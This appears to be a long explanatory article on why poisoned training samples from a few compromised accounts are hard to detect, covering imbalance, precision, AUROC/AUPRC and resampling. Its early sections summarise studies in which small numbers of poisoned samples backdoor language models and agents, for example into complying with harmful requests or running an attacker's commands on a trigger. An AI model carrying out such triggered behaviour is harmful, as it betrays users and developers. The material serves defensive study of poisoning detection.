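# Class imbalance in detecting targeted data poisoning from a few compromised accounts

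## How a few compromised accounts make poisoned samples rare

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds samples to the data, or alters existing ones, so that the model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. An added or altered sample is called a *poisoned sample*, and the model the attacker wants to influence is called the *main model*.

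One defence is to first train another model, a *detector*, to score each sample by how likely it is to be poisoned. The developers can then inspect or drop the samples with the highest scores. A detector usually learns from labelled examples of clean and poisoned samples, but there may be very few poisoned ones. Machine-learning researchers call this class imbalance and measure it with the *imbalance ratio*, the number of samples in the larger class divided by the number in the smaller. An attacker who controls only a few user accounts can add so few poisoned samples that the ratio reaches the thousands, and some kinds of attack can still do harm at that ratio.

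### Targeted and indiscriminate poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs, while in what the paper calls targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify particular inputs. A *backdoor* attack uses a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text. The poisoned samples pair the trigger with an output the attacker chose, and the trained model then gives that output whenever the trigger appears. Backdoors and attacks on particular inputs look much alike to a defender, because both change the main model's behaviour only on chosen inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss them. From here on, *targeted poisoning* means either of them.

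Spoiling a model in general takes a larger share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a known share ε of the tokens (the word fragments that such models read). They compared each model with a clean one of the same design, data budget and training schedule. Their yardstick was perplexity on clean text, which is high when a model predicts text badly. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

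Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Both C and a drifted with model size and training time. Under such a law, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share does. Halder and colleagues also prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on the share ε near a well-behaved clean optimum, the damage grows as ε², so an attacker who cuts the share tenfold keeps only a hundredth of the effect. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they propose is due to heavy-tailed data, but the damage still depends on the share. Because they studied overall degradation, they used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do.

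A targeted attacker has an easier task. Clean data contain few or no inputs with the trigger, so little in them contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned samples.

### How account data enters training sets

A *compromised account* is a contributor account that an attacker has taken over or created and uses to submit poisoned samples. Recommender systems are the clearest example. A shop or streaming service records ratings, clicks and purchases in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and uses similar rows to infer what a user may want next. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who opens new accounts on a site such as Amazon and clicks or buys with them, so that each account adds one row to the training data.

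Chatbots can learn from what users type. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that was meant to learn language from its conversations but learned offensive statements instead, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. Attackers could also submit poisoned conversations to a crowdsourced project for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), or give poisoned feedback when developers train a model on people's preferences between its answers. Developers also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but add that few people have studied how feasible this is.

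Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, draws on the public web, where anyone can edit Wikipedia or comment on an article. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

Shared datasets can spread poison from any contributor to everyone who downloads them. Some consist of web links rather than files, so a person who buys a linked address controls what later users download from it. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images, costs about $60. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets can lead not just to wrong answers but to the execution of malicious code.

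### The running example

Suppose a developer collects 100 samples from each of 10,000 accounts, for a total of 1,000,000. An attacker controls 5 of the accounts and submits 40 poisoned samples among the 100 from each, so the dataset holds 200 poisoned samples and 999,800 clean ones. The poisoned share is 0.02%, and the imbalance ratio of clean to poisoned samples is 999,800 / 200 = 4,999.

Unless stated otherwise, the developer knows all 200 poisoned samples and has labelled them correctly. Hardly any developer would know this much in practice, but the assumption separates the effect of rarity on a detector from the further harm done by missing or wrong labels.

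### Why the attacker can stay this small

The 200 poisoned samples are outnumbered by 999,800 clean ones, so the attack can work only if a very small share of poisoned data is enough to affect the model. Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

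The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. It was about as effective on the 13-billion-parameter model, where 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, as on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035%. The number of poisoned samples also largely decided the outcome in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

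This matters for detection because the imbalance ratio then grows nearly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If the developer in the running example gathered data from 100,000 accounts and the attacker still needed only 200 poisoned samples, the ratio would rise from 4,999 to 49,999.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) partly explains how an attack can succeed with few poisoned samples. In its model, a classifier separates two clouds of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cloud, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and flips their labels. A linear classifier responds to the trigger only through the shift in the poisoned points' average, and the attack's success depends on π·α². An attacker who cuts π by a factor of 100 must therefore make the trigger ten times stronger to compensate, which makes it easier to notice. Seddik and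 Seddik then add a neuron that responds to the square of the input along some direction. If the neuron learns that direction from the poisoned data, the direction turns towards the trigger, and success depends on π·α⁴. The same cut in π then requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. Accuracy on clean inputs changes in proportion to π², so the change is very small when π is small.

Experiments on standard image datasets agreed with the theory. At every poison share, networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features. However, the theory does not predict that a constant number of poisoned samples is enough. For a trigger of fixed strength, π still matters in the theory, but much less than linear reasoning would suggest.

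Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that when every training sample contains both the task and the trigger, the model cannot learn which one goes with the hidden trait, while adding clean samples of the same task lets it learn that the trait goes with the trigger. The poisoned share was almost 5%, far above 0.02%, and they too found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned samples,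 however many clean ones there are.

That minimum depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a hidden extra tool call. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, they too found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and not their share, but no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

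Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, so the backdoor had to survive several later stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. Success grew with model size. With the file path, it was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. They tried lower poison shares only with the rare string. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, although 250 documents had been enough for the gibberish attack.

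The 200 poisoned samples of the running example are thus plausibly enough for a simple behaviour but probably too few for an elaborate one. The imbalance is severe in either case. At 40 samples per account, an attacker who needed 750 poisoned samples would have to control 19 of the 10,000 accounts, and there would still be about 1,332 clean samples for every poisoned one.

### Two routes with measured shares

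Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text an attacker could get into pretraining data by posting public comments. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the web archive from which most pretraining text comes. They then replaced the comments on saved copies of such pages with their own texts, so that nothing harmful went onto the live web. Of these texts, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 0.13% of pages.

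That number is the chance that one attempt succeeds, not the share of documents that are poisoned. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try a little under 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. Even a campaign that reached every page could affect at most 0.13% of the documents, about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of Dolma 3, a large public pretraining dataset.

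To see whether such comments would matter, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models shifted towards the favoured company. Clean fine-tuning then removed more of the shift in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This runs against the trend that Hu and colleagues report, but they planted a command tied to a trigger rather than a general preference. It is not yet clear which result would carry over to the largest models.

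For recommender systems, the natural unit is the account. Earlier attacks needed more than 1% of a platform's users, or more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 0.1% and then 0.05%, the share of compromised accounts in the running example. Their attack, IndirectAD, promotes the target item indirectly, by using fake profiles to promote a trigger item that the intended audience is more inclined to like. The same profiles also contain the target item, so the recommender learns to associate the two, and the trigger item's popularity makes the target item more popular. To pick the trigger item, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on the platform's public data and tests which item is easiest to promote.

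When an attacker controlled 0.1% of accounts in a dataset of Amazon book purchases, the target item appeared among the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of real users. With 0.05% of accounts, it appeared for 0.38%. The closest comparable attack had a hit rate of zero in both cases. These hit rates are modest, but on a platform with a million users, 0.38% would be 3,800 people. Mao and colleagues also warn that using a small share of accounts isn't enough to keep an attack hidden, since profiles that always contain the same two items leave a pattern. A detector can learn from that pattern, but it has only a few examples.

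### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates make small attacks look more dependable than they are. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They tried to make a model mistake each picture for each of the nine other classes, 900 attacks in all, and ran each attack eight times. The attacker could make changes too small for a person to notice to 1% of the training images, but could not change the labels. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in less than 40% of the trials.

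Much of the difference depends on how consistently clean models classify the target picture correctly. Xu and colleagues train clean models from many random starting points and record how often the prediction for the target is right after each pass through the data. Poisoning is hard when the models nearly always classify the picture correctly and easy when their predictions vary. For some of the attacker's chosen classes, the success rate was 47.28% on the consistently classified pictures, against 93.83% on the others. Xu and colleagues also propose measuring the smallest single training step that would flip the model's prediction to the attacker's chosen class.

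None of this applies directly to backdoors, which Xu and colleagues left out because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends mostly on the trigger. The attacker in their tests also knew the clean data and the model's design, and controlled a share of the data fifty times larger than in the running example. An attacker with 200 samples who must change the model's answer on one well-learned input may well fail. An attacker who can choose among many inputs will pick an easy one, so the average understates the risk from that attacker.

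### Two imbalances that are easy to confuse

The imbalance that makes detection hard is between poisoned and clean samples in the detector's training data. It is separate from any imbalance between the main model's own classes. Suppose the main model in the running example sorts customer messages into complaints and everything else. If half of the 1,000,000 messages are labeled "complaint", the main model's classes are balanced. If only 10,000 are, the imbalance is 99 to 1. In both cases, the detector's training data has 4,999 clean samples for every poisoned one.

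The remedies are also separate. For detection, *rebalancing* means any change to the detector's training data or loss that gives the rare poisoned class more influence. Giving complaints more weight in the main model's training does not help the detector.

The rarity of poisoned samples can interact with imbalance between the dataset's classes. If a dataset of one million samples contains 200 poisoned ones, all labelled "complaint", and that class has 10,000 members, the poisoned samples make up 2% of the class but only 0.02% of the dataset. *RPP* (2026) reports that on datasets with extremely unequal classes, a poisoned share of 0.3% can give a backdoor a success rate above 95%.

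## What rarity does to a detector and to its measured performance

When only one sample in 5,000 is poisoned, a detector faces three separate problems. Most of its alarms are false, even if it rarely flags a clean sample. Clean samples account for nearly all of the error that training tries to reduce. The detector also has few poisoned samples to learn from. All three problems are called class imbalance, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

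### Why most alarms are false

A detector flags the samples that score above a chosen *threshold*. Its *recall* is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean samples it flags. Anyone acting on the flags also needs to know the *precision*, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

Precision follows from the two rates and the poisoned share π. Write R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Among N samples, πN are poisoned, and the detector flags πNR of them. The other (1 − π)N are clean, and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. N cancels out, which leaves

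precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F) = R / (R + ρF)

where ρ = (1 − π)/π is the imbalance ratio. R and F do not themselves depend on ρ, so, as Williams (2020) points out in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, anyone who knows them can predict the precision at any ratio.

In the running example ρ is 4,999. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 180 poisoned samples and 9,998 clean ones, so its precision is 1.8%. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-positive rate at the same recall, and of having the same 200 poisoned samples in a dataset ten times larger.

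| False-positive rate | False alarms in 1 million samples | Precision, 200 poisoned in 1 million | Precision, 200 poisoned in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 15% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 64% | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95% | 64% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. If the detector in the first row caught all 200 poisoned samples, its precision in the smaller dataset would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

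Axelsson made the same argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Those traces make up 0.002% of the records, a tenth of the poisoned share in the running example. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for 66% of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate, a recall of 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Axelsson expected most operators to have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms are false.

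Detectors have not come close to such rates. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1%, with a rare exception at 0.1%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same problem in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model reads. One detector's precision fell from 89.3% when 1 in 10 texts was an attack to 43.1% at 1 in 100 and 7.0% at 1 in 1,000. By the formula above, its precision at the running example's ratio would be about 1.5%.

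The false-positive rate also depends on which clean samples the detector is tested on. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A developer who measures the false-positive rate on typical samples will therefore underestimate the number of false alarms in a dataset with many unusual ones.

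How much low precision matters depends on what the developer does with flagged samples. If people inspect each one, a precision of 1.8% means reading about 57 samples for every poisoned one. If the developer drops them all, the same alarms remove 1% of the clean data, which may be acceptable. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. In one case they deleted 6% of the dataset, and the retrained classifier was more accurate on clean images and less vulnerable to the attack than after a rival defence that deleted 20%. Dropping samples without inspecting them is riskier when the false alarms fall mostly on unusual clean samples, because the main model may have few others of that kind to learn from.

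### How clean samples dominate training

A detector learns by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss is an average in which every sample counts equally, so it splits into two parts:

loss = π · (average loss on poisoned samples) + (1 − π) · (average loss on clean samples)

In the running example the weights are 0.0002 and 0.9998. The most common loss for this task is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A detector that starts by giving every sample a 50% chance of being poisoned has a loss of 0.693. If it learns only to answer 0.02% every time, the loss falls by 99.7%, to 0.0019, even though the detector still can't tell poisoned samples from clean ones. Learning to tell them apart can reduce the loss by at most another 0.0019.

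Training in small batches slows progress further. If each step uses 256 samples drawn at random, only about one batch in twenty contains a poisoned sample.

Accuracy, the share of samples that a detector classifies correctly, has the same defect. In the running example, a detector that flags nothing is 99.98% accurate, while the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is only 99.0% accurate. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the one that flags nothing. Weiss (2012) explains in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* that overall accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, weighted by class size, so a tiny gain on the common class can offset a large loss on the rare one. Even at the much milder imbalance of 5 to 10 to 1, Weiss reports that classifiers had an error rate on the rare class more than ten times that on the common class.

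Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, give an example in which a detector can flag nothing even without any flaw in its training. The rare class makes up 1% of the data and follows a normal distribution, while the common class follows a distribution with heavier tails. The most accurate possible rule flags nothing unless the centres of the two classes are at least about 8.7 of the rare class's standard deviations apart.

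None of this means that the detector must rank samples badly. For a detector that estimates probabilities correctly, Williams writes the effect of the training ratio as a single term:

log odds that x is poisoned = log [p(x | poisoned) / p(x | clean)] − log ρ

The first term on the right compares how common the features x are among poisoned and clean samples. The second is the same for every sample, so it lowers all the scores without changing their order. In the running example, a sample whose features are 1,000 times as common among poisoned samples as among clean ones has only a 17% probability of being poisoned. A 50% threshold would miss it, but it may well rank near the top, and lowering the threshold would be enough to catch it. This assumes that the detector has estimated the first term well, which requires enough poisoned samples.

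### A small share and a small count

Weiss distinguishes *relative rarity*, a small share of the data, from *absolute rarity*, a small number of examples. A dataset with 10 positive and 1,000 negative examples is much harder to learn from than one with 10,000 and 1,000,000, although the ratio is the same.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, works out how much the count matters for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Wang considers ever larger datasets in which the number of rare samples, n₁, keeps growing while their share shrinks towards zero. In that limit

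√n₁ · (estimated weights − true weights) → N(0, V)

where N(0, V) is a normal distribution around zero whose spread V does not depend on the number of common samples. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁. The textbook result, in which it shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, applies only if the rare share stays fixed.

To tell poisoned samples from clean ones, the detector has to estimate how the two groups differ, such as in their averages. In the running example, 999,800 clean samples determine the clean average almost exactly. Nearly all of the error in the estimated difference therefore comes from the 200 poisoned samples, and more clean samples cannot reduce that error.

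Wang's simulations fit the theorem. As the datasets grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples, the average number of rare samples grew from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the estimated weight fell about ninefold, which is close to the eightfold growth in rare samples and far from the thousandfold growth in total samples.

A dataset with 200 poisoned samples in a million has the same imbalance ratio, 4,999, as one with 20,000 in a hundred million. The weights in the loss are also the same, and so is precision at given values of R and F. Yet by Wang's result, the standard errors of the second detector's estimates should be about a tenth as large. If the attack needs a nearly constant number of samples, as Souly and colleagues found, the dataset is likely to grow while the attacker's contribution does not. Going from one million samples to ten million then cuts precision at a fixed false-positive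 rate, as the table shows, but the detector can learn about as much as before.

Wang's proof covers only logistic regression, though Wang conjectures that the conclusion holds more generally. The proof also describes a limit, and 200 samples may be far from it. One of Dey and Islam's image encoders turns each picture into 768 numbers. Even a simple detector that takes these numbers as input has more weights to estimate than the running example has poisoned samples. Weiss gives no general cutoff for absolute rarity, because the cutoff depends on the number of features and the pattern's complexity.

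The poisoned samples may carry less information than their number suggests. Wang assumes independent samples, but the 40 poisoned samples from one account could be variants of a single text. If the five accounts used five different triggers, the detector would have only 40 examples of each. Weiss calls it *within-class imbalance* when some patterns in a class are much rarer than others. In the experiments he describes, the rarest patterns had by far the highest error rates.

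### ROC and precision-recall curves

Recall, false-positive rate and precision all change with the threshold, so researchers often summarise a detector's performance over every threshold. The *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall, and the area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the poisoned share, which is 0.0002 in the running example.

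Since neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the imbalance ratio, a detector can have an excellent AUROC even when nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose detector A scores 1% of the clean samples, 9,998 of them, above every poisoned sample, and ranks all 200 poisoned samples just below. Its AUROC is 0.99, but its first 9,998 alarms are all false, its precision never rises above 2%, and its AUPRC is about 0.01. Detector B ranks 100 poisoned samples at the top and scatters the other 100 at random among the clean ones. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but its AUPRC is about 0.5. A developer who can inspect only 1,000 samples would find half the poisoned samples with B and none with A.

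Real detectors show milder versions of this gap. Dey and Islam compared two methods of scoring suspicious labels and found that the methods differed much more in AUPRC than in AUROC. This was partly because one score could take only 21 values, so hundreds of samples tied for most suspicious. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold set in training to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were, it would raise about 250 for every true one, a precision of 0.4%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a review of 30 papers from leading security conferences, found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable.

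It would be wrong to conclude that AUPRC is always the better measure for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against that common belief in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of [F(t) / q(t)]

Both averages run over the scores t of the poisoned samples. F(t) is the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and q(t) is the share of all samples that score above t. Because AUPRC divides by q(t), a false alarm near the top of the ranking counts for much more than one further down, whereas AUROC counts all false alarms equally. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on how people will use the detector, not on the imbalance. AUPRC suits a search in which false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the list matters,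 while AUROC suits a screening task in which a miss is the more serious error.

Detectors A and B confirm this. If the developer can accept losing the 10,198 highest-scoring samples, about 1% of the data, A removes all of the poison and B removes only about half. The two areas can rank A and B differently because the detectors' ROC curves cross. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that when one curve lies above the other everywhere, both areas give the same ranking.

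McDermott and colleagues also warn that when positives are much rarer in one subgroup than in another, choosing a model by AUPRC tends to favour improvements in the subgroup where they are more common. A developer who pools data from two sources could therefore end up with a detector that works mainly on the more heavily poisoned source.

### Measurement at a fixed review capacity

Developers often know how many samples people can inspect, and then it is simpler to ask how much of the poison those people would find. Fraiman and Fraiman formalize this as maximizing recall while flagging at most a given share of the data. They prove that the best rule ranks samples by p(x | poisoned) / p(x | clean), the ratio in Williams's formula, and flags from the top until it reaches the limit.

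They also propose a measure, M, for detectors that may exceed the limit. M equals recall if the detector flags no more samples than people can review. Otherwise

M = recall × (review capacity / number of flagged samples)

Suppose the developer in the running example can review 1,000 samples. The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 10,178, so M is 0.9 × 1,000 / 10,178, or 8.8%, and the reviewers find about 18 poisoned samples. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector flags only 280 samples and M is the full 90%. The formula assumes that reviewers pick at random among the flagged samples. They would usually find more poisoned samples by starting with the highest scores, but with a ranking like detector A's they would find none that way.

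Fraiman and Fraiman tested their approach on records of Taiwanese credit card clients, resampled so that as few as 0.5% defaulted. At a default rate of 2%, a bank with 10,000 clients would have 200 future defaulters. If the bank could review 600 clients, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) adjusted to that limit would find about 60 of the defaulters. The same kind of model with its standard threshold would find fewer than one. The difference is largely due to the standard threshold, which flags almost nobody. Reviewing 600 clients at random would find 12 defaulters, so the adjusted model is about five times better than chance, which is a useful but smaller gain. The 2% default rate is also a hundred times the poisoned share in the running example.

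The developer wants a main model that the attack does not affect, and even the number of poisoned samples found is only a proxy for that. On one pair of image classes, Dey and Islam found that an established label-cleaning method had a higher AUROC than their own audit, but the attack was 2.6 times as successful after retraining as it was with their audit. They also found that past a certain point, catching more poison no longer reduced the attack's success. In the running example, a recall of 50% would leave 100 poisoned samples, too few for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, but an attacker who expected this could submit more.

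### The uncertainty of a measured recall

To measure recall, the developer has to hold out some known poisoned samples from training. Suppose there are twelve, and the detector flags ten. The measured recall is 83%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 98%. Even if the detector flagged all twelve, the interval would reach down to 74%, so a test this small cannot distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one.

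If 120 of the 200 poisoned samples are used for testing and the detector flags 100 of them, the interval narrows to about 75% to 90%. But that leaves only 80 for training, and by Wang's result the typical error in the detector's weights would be nearly 60% larger than with all 200.

Clean samples are plentiful, but measuring the very low false-positive rates that matter also takes many of them. One of the detectors in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless runs. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would put its precision below 4% at the running example's ratio. A developer would need about 30,000 clean test samples with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.01%.

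The test set does not have to contain poison at its real share. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Precision measured on such a mix is a poor guide to precision in use. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends using a test set large enough to estimate recall and the false-positive rate reliably, then computing precision for any class ratio of interest. Discarding attacks until their share is realistic is worse. When Abbasi and colleagues did so in an earlier version of their study, the confidence interval for one detector's average precision was about two and a half times as wide as with the full set.

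These calculations treat the test samples as independent, but twelve poisoned samples from a single account may amount to little more than one test. If the detector trained on other poisoned samples from that account, its measured recall will also be higher than its true recall, which is a reason to split training and test data by account.

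## Resampling, class weights and thresholds

A developer with one detector and few known poisoned samples can change the training data so that poison looks less rare, or change the loss so that errors on poison count for more. It is simpler to leave the training alone and lower the threshold for flagging a sample. The table shows how the usual methods affect the running example when the developer wants the two classes to have equal influence.

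| Method | Clean samples in training | Poisoned samples in training | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | 200 | 200 | Apparent share of poison |
| Random oversampling | 999,800 | 200 originals, each present 4,999 times | Apparent share of poison |
| Class weights | 999,800 | 200, each with a weight of 4,999 | Apparent share of poison, through the loss |
| SMOTE | 999,800 | 200 originals and 999,600 synthetic ones | Apparent share and shape of the poisoned class |
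| Borderline-SMOTE | 999,800 | As SMOTE, but built from only some of the originals | Apparent share and shape of the poisoned class |
| Lower threshold | 999,800 | 200 | Only the decision rule |

SMOTE and its variants change the shape of the poisoned class, meaning the distribution of features among poisoned samples, p(x | poisoned) in Williams's formula. This relies on the guess that anything between two known poisoned samples is also poisoned.

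### Random undersampling

Undersampling keeps all 200 poisoned samples and a random fraction β of the clean ones. To keep 200 clean samples, the developer sets β to 200 / 999,800, or about 0.0002. The detector then trains on 400 samples instead of a million, which takes very little time.

Its scores no longer match the real share of poison, but the developer can work out by how much. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the relation from Bayes' rule. Take all the samples with the same features x, and let p be the share of them that are poisoned in the full dataset. Undersampling keeps every poisoned one, which is a share p of the group, and a fraction β of the clean ones, which is β(1 − p). The score s of a well-trained detector estimates the poisoned share of what remains:

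s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Multiplying out gives sp + sβ(1 − p) = p. Collecting the terms in p gives βs = p(βs − s + 1), and so

p = βs / (βs − s + 1)

The derivation requires that clean samples be kept without regard to their features. Undersampling then multiplies the odds of poison by 1/β, which is about 5,000 here. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 0.02%, the share of poison in the whole dataset. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to about 0.18%, 1.9% and 17%. A sample is as likely to be poisoned as clean only when its score reaches about 0.9998.

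The correction doesn't change the order of the samples, because p always rises with s. A developer who inspects the 1,000 highest scores therefore doesn't need it. Reading the scores as probabilities does require the correction. Without it, 10,000 samples with a score of 0.9 would seem to include 9,000 poisoned ones, when the right number is about 18.

By Wang's result, clean samples stop helping once they far outnumber the poisoned ones, but balancing the classes completely also discards clean samples that would still help. If the two classes are equally spread out, the variance of the estimated difference between their averages is proportional to 1/200 + 1/n₀, where 200 is the number of poisoned samples and n₀ is the number of clean samples kept. With n₀ = 200, the typical error is 41% larger than with the full dataset. With 2,000 it is 5% larger, and with 20,000 only 0.5%. Keeping 20,000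 clean samples would still cut the training data by 98% and raise the share of poison to 1%.

Averages also hide the variety lost when most clean samples are discarded. Suppose 1,000 of the 1 million clean samples are in a language that few contributors use. A random selection of 200 clean samples has an 82% chance of including none of them, and the detector may then treat the unfamiliar language as a sign of poison. If it flagged all 1,000, those errors alone would produce a false-positive rate of 0.1% and limit precision to 15% at 90% recall. A random selection of 20,000 clean samples would include about 20 in that language.

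Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also ask when undersampling improves the ranking. It stretches small differences between low probabilities, which makes them easier to see, but the estimates become noisier because there are fewer samples. For two samples with nearly the same p, they find that the ranking improves when

β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(νₛ / ν)

where ν is the variance of the detector's estimates when it trains on everything and νₛ the variance after undersampling. The left side is the factor by which undersampling stretches the difference. At β = 0.0002 it exceeds 1 only where p is below about 1.4%, and at p = 50% it is 0.0008. If undersampling always makes the estimates noisier, as they assume, complete balance can improve the order only among samples that are probably clean, and it damages the order at the top of the list, where reviewers start. That assumption may be too pessimistic for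 scores close to 1, which have little room to vary.

### Copies and class weights

Random oversampling keeps all the clean samples and repeats the poisoned ones. For complete balance, each of the 200 has to appear 4,999 times. The training set then has 1,999,600 rows, so each pass takes about twice as long. A *class weight* avoids the extra rows by multiplying the loss on each poisoned sample by a factor w. With w = 4,999, both methods minimise the same sum:

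total loss = (sum of losses on clean samples) + 4,999 · (sum of losses on poisoned samples)

Any detector that depends on the data only through this sum, and whose training finds the sum's minimum, is the same either way. Logistic regression trained to convergence is an example. Its scores rise just as they would after undersampling with β = 1/w, so the same correction applies.

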